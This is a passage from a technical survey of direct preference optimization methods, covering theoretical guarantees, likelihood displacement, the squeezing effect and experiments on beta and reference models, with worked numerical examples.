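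When the policy makes a preferred response 50 times as likely as the reference model does, DPO's score at a beta of 0.1 is 0.39, while χPO's is 5.39. χPO therefore reaches a given margin with a much smaller change in the policy. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, χPO's ideal policy at this beta makes a response at most 11 times as likely as the reference model does, while DPO's ideal policy can make a response thousands of times as likely.

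### What the chi-squared guarantee promises

For a dataset of $n$ pairs, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's average reward falls short of that of any comparison policy $\pi'$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

if beta suits that comparison. Here $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $V$ limits the range of the implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound involves the coverage of the comparison policy only. Theorists call this single-policy concentrability. Since the reference model has a coverage coefficient of 1, the trained policy can't be much worse than its starting point once there is enough data. Earlier bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, so one badly covered policy can ruin them even when a good,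 well-covered policy exists.

For example, suppose the reference model writes a safe response half the time, a good one and a bad one 0.5% of the time each, and a worthless one otherwise. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, respectively. In about 13% of datasets of 100 pairs, neither the good response nor the bad one appears, so a learner choosing between the true rewards and a version with the good and bad responses' rewards swapped can't tell which is right.

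If it picks the wrong version, the ideal DPO policy at a beta of 0.1 writes the bad response 60% of the time and has an average reward of 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. χPO's policy writes it 3% of the time and has an average reward of 0.47. Comparing the two methods at the same beta isn't fair, but χPO still does better when beta is tuned for each, with a best possible average of 0.48 against DPO's 0.42. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap in learning rates widens with more data, in versions of the problem where the rare responses become rarer as the dataset grows. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't secure this guarantee for general policy classes, though earlier papers had proved that it does under a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

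In a small test on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO did about equally well at DPO's usual settings, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8% against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o. χPO held up far better with more passes over the data or a lower beta. This fits the theory, under which χPO should protect against over-optimization but not necessarily improve results when there is no over-optimization.

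The guarantee also requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can achieve this guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which can be circular. The data may cover a policy that wins or ties against every opponent, and cover it well, but a learner can't recognize that policy without data on opponents that might beat the alternatives.

### Data from an unknown source

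Every result so far assumes that the reference model generated the dataset's responses. This assumption fails for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities developers can't obtain. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore doesn't measure how well the data cover a response.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use disagreement between models instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly altered DPO loss. To save memory, PEPO represents each policy as a small set of weights added to a shared model. A response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards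 on a common scale.

Ignoring that correction, suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The lower values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14 after rescaling. The third response, which is much more likely under one policy than the other, gets much less than its average of 0.25. The program can't calculate the rescaling for real text, but it can draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lower value divided by that policy's own. In this example, it accepts 70% of draws. When the policies differ greatly, it rejects most draws, so the method moves some computation from training to use.

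Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. They prove it only for the tabular case, in which prompts and responses form finite lists and the policy can set every probability independently. The scale correction averages over other examples of the same prompt, so it can't be computed exactly for a new prompt. With approximate corrections, they report better results than DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

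### What ratings add to pairs

The factor $e^{2R}$ in χPO's guarantee comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than another, nearly every label favors it, so the labels provide very little information about how much better it is. A learner needs about 5 labels to estimate a reward difference of 1 with a standard error of 1, but about 150 to estimate a difference of 5 with the same standard error. In either case, a single direct rating of both responses could replace all those labels if it measured the difference with that standard error.

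This is the statistical argument for methods such as RPO, which fit a measured gap. It holds only if ratings are about equally accurate across the scale and raters use the scale consistently. Ratings also do not reduce the coverage problem, because precise scores for two recorded responses give no direct information about a third.

### When the policy can't express the true reward

More data and better coverage don't help if no setting of the model's parameters produces the right implicit rewards. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that even with unlimited data, DPO then settles for the closest fit it can express, by minimizing

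$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the true preference probability, $p_\theta$ the one implied by the policy, and $n_{y,y'}$ the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. If the policy can match every $p^*$, the counts don't matter. Otherwise, they decide which errors the fit tolerates.

Their example has three responses, here called P, Q and R, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and writes them in proportion to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can favor P over R only by also favoring R over Q. The reference model is uniform, with $\theta = 0$. At a beta of 1, the exact solutions are:

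| Pairs in the dataset | P | Q | R | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Only P against R | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Only P against Q | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Only Q against R | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| All three equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

When nearly all comparisons are between P and R, DPO correctly learns that P beats R, and in doing so makes the best response, Q, much less likely. The average reward falls below that of the reference model. RLHF with the same one-parameter policy can't do this, because it optimizes the average reward directly. (The dataset of Q against R gives a higher reward than RLHF, but only by moving further from the reference model than a beta of 1 justifies. After the KL penalty, its score is 1.09, and RLHF's is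 1.15.)

The reference model writes each response a third of the time, so DPO fails here despite perfect global coverage. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' positive result, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. The example shows that coverage alone doesn't guarantee this accuracy. It also requires very lopsided data. If pairs were drawn at random from the uniform reference model, all three comparisons would appear equally often, and DPO would move the policy in the right direction, though not far enough.

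Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It gives each recorded response an adjustable number, $\delta$, which it adds to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss and discards after training. Without constraints, these numbers could fit all the labels without any change to the policy. AuxDPO therefore penalizes combinations of them that would, to a first approximation, change the policy RLHF chooses.

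In the example, this constraint forces P and Q to have the same $\delta$. The extra numbers cancel between P and Q, but they can absorb the part of the comparisons with R that the policy can't fit. AuxDPO can then match all three preference probabilities exactly, so $\theta$ is $-0.5/\beta$ for any mix of pairs, as long as the dataset compares P with Q directly or compares both of them with R. The approximation also needs a large beta. At a beta of 10, AuxDPO and exact RLHF both give a $\theta$ of about −0.05, but at a beta of 1, AuxDPO gives −0.5 and exact RLHF gives −1.

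Gopalan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback with their method, scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 31.7% with IPO. The gain is large, but it may not come from correcting misspecification, because the method's free parameter for each response can also offset the effect of wrong labels.

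### Which model is too small?

The example favors RLHF because its reward model is perfect and only the policy is restricted. DPO can do better when only the reward model is restricted. Suppose the policy can take any form, but the reward model can only give P, Q and R scores of $s$, $-s$ and 0. With all three pairs equally common and a beta of 1, RLHF fits the wrong rewards and gets an average true reward of 1.17. DPO has no separate reward model, so it recovers the true reward differences and gets 1.58. If the policy and the reward model have the same restriction, both methods give the same policy in this example, with an average true reward of 1.17.

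Neither RLHF nor DPO is better under every kind of misspecification. RLHF has the advantage when rewards are easier to represent than a policy that writes well, and DPO has it when the reward model is weaker than the policy model. Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Understanding the performance gap in preference learning*. Gopalan and colleagues credit them with an earlier example in which DPO never moves from the reference model, but object that the example relies on an unusually symmetric reward.

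Even when DPO and RLHF share an optimum, that optimum may not rank responses as people do. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the dispreferred response and the reward difference is 1, the optimal policy makes the preferred response more likely only if beta is below about 0.22. IPO has a similar problem, since its fixed target can be too small to correct the reference model. Equivalence with RLHF therefore guarantees the right change from the reference model, but the resulting policy matches people's ranking only if the reference model isn't too far wrong for the chosen beta.

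### From theorems to training runs

These guarantees are far too loose to predict results in practice. χPO's bound contains the logarithm of the number of policies, $|\Pi|$. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has about $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ is then about 1,200, before multiplying by the bound's other factors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so a bound of 1,200 is uninformative. A short fine-tuning run can reach only a tiny fraction of those settings, but the theorem doesn't specify how many.

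Most of the results also describe exact minimizers of a loss, or policies that satisfy an accuracy condition, without establishing which of these policies gradient descent will find. Gopalan and colleagues object that although the bad policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample exists, it isn't clear that DPO would ever output it. Their own example avoids this objection because they solve for the minimizer, but the example has only one parameter. Their general analysis assumes a beta well above 1, while DPO's usual value is 0.1.

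The guarantees for χPO require realizability, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the ideal policy exactly. No one can check this for a transformer. Gopalan and colleagues' example shows that when realizability fails, the direction of the error can depend on the mix of response pairs in the data. A developer can at least inspect that mix, for instance by checking whether a dataset mostly compares good answers with terrible ones and rarely with slightly better ones.

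## Measurements during training: why the preferred response can become less likely

To see where gradient descent leads in practice, researchers record log-probabilities during training, and they often see preferred responses become less likely.

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −10 and the dispreferred one with −11, and training lowers them to −14 and −25. The log-ratios are then −4 and −14. With a beta of 0.1, the margin has risen from 0 to 1 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, but the preferred response is about 55 times less likely than before.

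Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, in which training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other responses gain what the preferred and rejected responses lose. In the example, these two together lose only 0.006% of the total probability, but similar updates to the many responses that resemble them have a larger effect. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

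Some displacement may be unavoidable. If the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive, so any change to the policy on those prompts makes them less likely on average. But a preferred response is often the better of two samples or the work of another model, and then the average can rise. DPO therefore doesn't always lower the likelihood of preferred responses, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers concluded from this identity that it must.

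### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Earlier papers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on training with many examples or many tokens, or on the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary. They gave each model a statement related to the view that the ends justify the means, and asked whether it was something the model would say. After one pass of SFT on such prompts, they trained the model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with a one-token preferred answer and a one-token dispreferred answer. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts:

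| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
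| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other forms of "sure" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign, because the notable gains went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The harmful cases came from pairs of responses with similar meanings. In the runs that preferred "No" to "Never", the statements expressed the view that the ends justify the means, so a model that switched to "Yes" endorsed a view it was being trained to reject.

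The results were similar with IPO and with models that had skipped SFT. Long responses, large datasets and an SFT stage may all make displacement worse, but none of them is necessary for it.

### Where the probability goes

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, $h$. Each token $z$ has an unembedding vector, $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$. Raising the log-probability of the preferred token $w$ relative to that of the dispreferred token $l$ moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding vector has a positive inner product with $W_w - W_l$.

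Suppose the first coordinate of each vector represents negation and the second represents how ordinary the word is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then $(2,1) - (3,-1) = (-1,2)$, which means less negative and more ordinary. "Yes" fits that description better than "No" does. Moving $h$ by half the difference, with the token vectors held fixed, gives:

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
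| Token vector | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Change in logit | 0 | −2.5 | +2 |
| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.46 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, as the loss requires, and nearly all the lost probability has gone to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for a single pair of one-token responses. The preferred token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

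$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle.$$

The first term measures how similar the two tokens' vectors are. The second measures how well other likely tokens match the direction of the update. Other parts of the full formula raise the preferred token's probability, partly because training also adjusts the token vectors, so displacement occurs only when the terms above outweigh them. In the actual models, the part of $W_w - W_l$ perpendicular to the preferred token's vector was larger than the part along it for every pair in the table. An update can therefore easily favor tokens unrelated or opposite to the preferred one.

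### The CHES score

In longer responses, the hidden vectors at each position matter as well. An update at one position affects another position in proportion to the inner product of their hidden vectors. If the preferred and dispreferred responses produce similar hidden vectors, pushing one down also tends to push the other down. Razin and colleagues summarize this in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

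$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2.$$

Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden vector after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of a response. A higher score predicts more displacement. If the summed vectors are (2, 1) for the preferred response and (3, 1) for the dispreferred one, the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If the dispreferred response's sum is (−1, 2) instead, the score is 0 − 5 = −5.

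The theorem behind the score assumes that hidden vectors can be adjusted freely, and it describes only the instantaneous change in log-probability. It also multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. In the score, Razin and colleagues set all these coefficients to 1, although only about 69% of them were positive on average in their measurements. The score is therefore a rough approximation that needs to be tested experimentally.

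"Unintentional Unalignment" tested whether CHES scores predict displacement, the drop in the preferred response's likelihood during training. It scored pairs from UltraFeedback, took five subsets of 512 pairs centered on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score, and trained models on each subset separately with DPO. The order of the subsets by CHES score was the same as their order by displacement. Preferred responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring subset and more likely in the lowest-scoring one. Neither edit distance (how many changes turn one text into the other) nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden vectors predicted displacement. The CHES score also worked on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

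Length may explain part of this result. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive. A longer dispreferred response therefore tends to raise the CHES score, and high-scoring pairs often had longer dispreferred responses. In this test, Razin and colleagues compared CHES with two other similarity measures but not with a simple difference in length. To filter data, they used a length-normalized version that replaces each sum of hidden vectors with the average of those vectors.

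In theory, training on one prompt can also lower the probability of the preferred response to another, even when the two prompts have different preferences. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this interference when a model is trained on many pairs together, and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

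Displacement did serious harm when Razin and colleagues tried to make two safety-trained chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model being trained. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses got the same label, a small reward model chose between them. They trained on 85% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

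Both models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO reduced the loss on these pairs but cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain these drops, because the only goal here was to make the models refuse.

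Choosing the preferred response at random when both were of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings were not the cause. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of compliant answers, and refusal rates fell in both cases. When both responses are refusals, training lowers the probability of the dispreferred one but, because the two are similar, does little to raise the probability of the preferred one. Compliant answers can then become more likely.

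They then tried three remedies:

- Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss on the same data prevented the fall in refusals.
- Replacing the responses with SORRY-Bench's "gold" ones, which came from many models and carried human labels, also prevented it, and preferred responses became more likely.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did.

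Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell when more were kept. The filter mostly favored pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which are the only pairs that directly teach the model to refuse. A developer could probably get much of the same benefit by using the judge's labels to discard the other pairs. The CHES score should be more useful where no such labels exist, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering with it improves general chat models.

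### Near-identical pairs and DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues had already linked displacement to pairs of similar responses in early 2024, measuring similarity by edit distance. The shared opening of two responses contributes nothing to DPO's margin, because the same tokens have the same probabilities in both. After the first difference, shared tokens appear in slightly different contexts. DPO raises each token's probability in the preferred response's context and lowers it in the other, but the hidden vectors for the two contexts are similar, so these updates largely cancel and give the preferred response little net support.

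Such pairs are easy to find in UltraFeedback. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives one in which the preferred answer calls Dan "the protagonist" and the other is "Dan got coke out of the cooler." In another, both answers are "Female," which is harmless in DPO because the margin is always zero and produces no gradient.

Edit distance can miss similarity in how a model represents two responses. "No" and "Never" are different tokens, but a model may represent them with similar vectors. This may be why edit distance mattered in Pal and colleagues' controlled cases but didn't predict displacement across UltraFeedback.

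Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \lambda\max\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

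In the opening example, the log-ratios are −4 and −14, so the expression in square brackets is $10 - 4\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 2.5, this expression is negative and the loss is higher than at the start of training. The penalty is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, and the loss is then the ordinary DPO loss.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, which depends on how unlikely the dispreferred response is. A softmax turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most probability, and unlikely tokens may lose probability even though the step doesn't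 lower their logits.

The following example takes one step of size 1 on the logits:

| | Most likely token | Preferred | Another token | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| After pushing down the dispreferred token | 0.958 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| After also pushing up the preferred token | 0.834 | 0.126 | 0.037 | 0.003 |

In the second row, the dispreferred token loses only 0.008 in probability, but the most likely token gains 0.058, mostly from the other two tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the dispreferred token must lose probability and the most likely other token must gain it. The effect is generally stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and the dispreferred token is very unlikely.

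Experiments to test this idea used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the preferred and dispreferred responses in the data, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text all became less likely. The likelihood of the preferred responses' paraphrases fell more slowly than that of the dispreferred responses' paraphrases, so the models were still learning the preference.

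To find where the preferred responses' lost probability went, the researchers recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which is strong evidence that the predictions became more concentrated. However, these tokens don't form a response that the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding text of the preferred response, not from its own earlier predictions. Eight passes is also many more than a typical DPO run uses.

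The squeezing effect also occurs outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, and *SPS* (2026) describes how the effect concentrates probability and reduces diversity during reinforcement learning.

### Where the explanations conflict

The last row of the example shows the main objection to explaining displacement by squeezing. When DPO pushes the preferred token up and the dispreferred token down equally hard, the side effects on all the other logits cancel, and the preferred token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.126. Razin and colleagues prove that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analyzed, with one-token responses and a fixed hidden vector, the preferred token cannot become less likely. For one-token responses, displacement therefore requires the hidden vector to change, as it does in the "No" and "Never" example.

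The proof does not rule out squeezing in longer responses. After the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts and next-token probabilities also differ, so the side effects need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated for longer responses, and they regard the two analyses as compatible. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "displacement" and "squeezing" as synonyms, but reserving "displacement" for the observed fall in the preferred response's probability and "squeezing" for one possible cause is clearer.

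If similarity is the problem, the most harmful pairs are those with two nearly equivalent responses, but if squeezing is the problem, they are those with a dispreferred response that the policy would almost never write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives the squeezing explanation for models that process images and text. It attributes the problem to poorly controlled gradients from "easy negatives", which are dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from preferred ones.

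Ren and Sutherland's account implies that on-policy data should help, because a model does not assign such low probability to its own samples. But the refusal experiment used the model's own samples and still produced severe displacement, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement when the two responses are too similar. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the dataset.

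Ren and Sutherland's remedy supports their mechanism. They ran SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before DPO, so that the dispreferred ones would be less unlikely when DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, the modified model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one, according to both ChatGPT and Claude 3. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. Other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicted. But the modified model had trained on twice as many responses during SFT, which may account for some of its advantage.

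### Remedies and the margin they cost

CPO and SLiC-HF add a supervised term on the preferred response. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, such a term with weight $\lambda$ adds the nonnegative amount $\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. In the opening example, DPO's loss improves by 0.38 while the preferred log-probability falls by 4, so with a weight above 0.095 the same change would increase the total loss. Unlike DPO-Positive's penalty, the supervised term still applies once the preferred response reaches its reference probability, so it keeps moving the policy toward the recorded text. In Meng and colleagues' SimPO experiments, a supervised term recovered arithmetic accuracy but lowered the length-controlled win rate by about twelve points.

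DPO-Shift instead weakens the push on the dispreferred response, by multiplying its implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

With $f = 0.75$, the opening example has a shifted margin of 0.65 and a loss of 0.42. The loss still favors displacement here, though less than DPO does, and $f$ would have to be below 0.29 to reverse this. When the two responses are identical, their implicit rewards no longer cancel, so DPO-Shift acts like a weak supervised term.

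Yang and colleagues prove that after one training step, DPO-Shift and DPO differ by an amount proportional to $1-f$, both in the preferred log-probability and in a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive. DPO-Shift gives the preferred response a higher log-probability than DPO does if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, using an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, they found that a smaller $f$ would increase the preferred log-probability in 71.4% of pairs and reduce the margin measure in 81.7%. They therefore recommend an $f$ close to 1, either fixed or changing linearly during training. They report that DPO-Shift can beat DPO on MT-Bench and that it consistently won their own head-to-head comparison, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

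This trade-off is hard to avoid when the two responses are similar. Raising the probability of the preferred response also raises that of the dispreferred one, and most of the extra margin comes from lowering the dispreferred response's probability. Filtering out the pairs that cause the conflict avoids it, but in the refusal experiment this removed at least 85% of the data.

Researchers have continued to propose remedies. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge to reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of dispreferred responses. *ACPO* (2026) applies asymmetric constraints in vision-language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty from which the loss is derived. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a two-level optimization problem, motivated partly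 by DPO's strong dependence on its SFT starting point.

The sharpness-aware work keeps the preference loss and changes the optimizer. It traces squeezing to updates that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses sharpness-aware minimization to restrain them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs with a weak or ambiguous signal can still be useful, and treats them as comparison signals instead of applying a margin-based loss. It still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct methods, so the earlier remedies evidently haven't solved it.

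### Displacement is not the same as ranking a pair wrongly

Training can make a preferred response more likely but still leave it less likely than the dispreferred one. Chen and colleagues measured this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the dispreferred one. DPO trainers usually log a different accuracy, which compares implicit rewards and so measures change from the reference model.

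| Log-probabilities, preferred / dispreferred | Before | After | Displacement | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | −10 / −11 | −14 / −25 | Yes | Right |
| Second pair | −60 / −40 | −55 / −45 | No | Wrong |

DPO's margin improves by 1 in both cases at a beta of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% for most of the chat models they tested in 2024. On AlpacaFarm, the DPO-trained Zephyr 7B scored 42% with total log-probabilities and 54% with per-token averages. A perfectly optimized model with accurate preference shares would have scored about 99% and 98% (medians over a range of betas). Length explains some of the 42% score, because preferred responses are often longer and so tend to have lower total log-probabilities, but it can't explain the whole gap.

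They also prove that if the reference model favors the dispreferred response by $c$ in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its DPO loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.31 for a gap of 10 and 0.007 for a gap of 50. The second pair in the table started with a gap of 20, so its loss must fall to 0.13, but it is still 0.31. Poor ranking thus comes mainly from the reference model's initial gap and how soon training stops, while displacement concerns whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls.

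### When a fall in probability matters

For general chat, displacement often accompanies better responses. Many developers have improved their models with DPO, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in such training. A question about travel plans has many good answers, so a policy can become less likely to produce the recorded one and still produce another that people like. As the SimPO margin increased in Meng and colleagues' experiments, preferred responses became less likely on average, while the win rate first rose and then fell.

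Chen and colleagues saw a similar turning point with ranking accuracy. They had GPT-4 judge their 2.8-billion-parameter model's responses to 500 training prompts during DPO training. At first, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. They suspect that widening the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model learned in pretraining.

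Displacement is much more dangerous when most of the alternatives are bad. A math problem usually has few correct answers, which is one reason some developers add a likelihood term when training on math. An unsafe request has many acceptable refusals, but the refusal experiment shows that probability can still shift to harmful answers instead of other refusals.

A developer can detect displacement from the implicit rewards that DPO trainers already log. If the average reward for preferred responses is negative, those responses have, on average, become less likely than under the reference model. The logs don't show which responses have gained probability, and the margin may look good even as refusals disappear. To distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement, the developer has to sample responses from the policy during training and read or score them.

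## Controlled experiments on beta, the reference model and the choice of pairs

What a policy learns and how far it drifts from the reference model depend on settings that a developer can change one at a time. Beta is the obvious one because it is supposed to control this drift, but in practice it does so only loosely.

### Why beta does not fix the KL divergence

Beta and the rewards exactly determine the ideal policy's KL divergence from the reference model. In a training run, however, the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the divergence is initially zero for every beta. How far the policy then moves depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the data.

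With $h$ as the log-ratio margin before multiplication by beta, DPO's weight on a pair is $\sigma(-\beta h)$. When $h$ reaches 20, the weight is 0.12 at a beta of 0.1 but still 0.45 at a beta of 0.01, where $h$ would have to reach 200 before the weight fell to 0.12. Beta therefore sets how soon the push on a pair fades. (Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, but optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp rescale gradients by their recent size, which largely cancels that effect.)

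The gradient never reaches zero on a pair with a single label, so a higher learning rate or more passes over the data can widen the margin further at any beta. The loss also depends only on the recorded responses, while the KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the policy. A published value of beta is therefore hard to interpret without the other training settings.

### A sweep of beta

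Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with DPO at five values of beta. One was the Mistral model from which Zephyr-β began, and the other was Tulu 2, built on Llama 2. Each run made three passes over UltraFeedback, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, both in percent:

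| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 / 43.5 | 8.5 / 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 / 49.5 | 9.4 / 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 / 51.3 | 10.0 / 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 / 54.4 | 10.5 / 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 / 60.5 | 7.9 / 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 / 70.4 | Degenerate text / 68.0 |

The developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had both used a beta of 0.1, and the best values here are five to ten times smaller. The best value is also close to the point where training goes wrong. Halving Tulu 2's beta from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered its score to below where it started, and halving it again ruined the model. With about 800 test prompts, chance can shift a win rate near 10% by about a percentage point, so Tulu 2's small gains are uncertain, but its collapse is too large to be due to chance.

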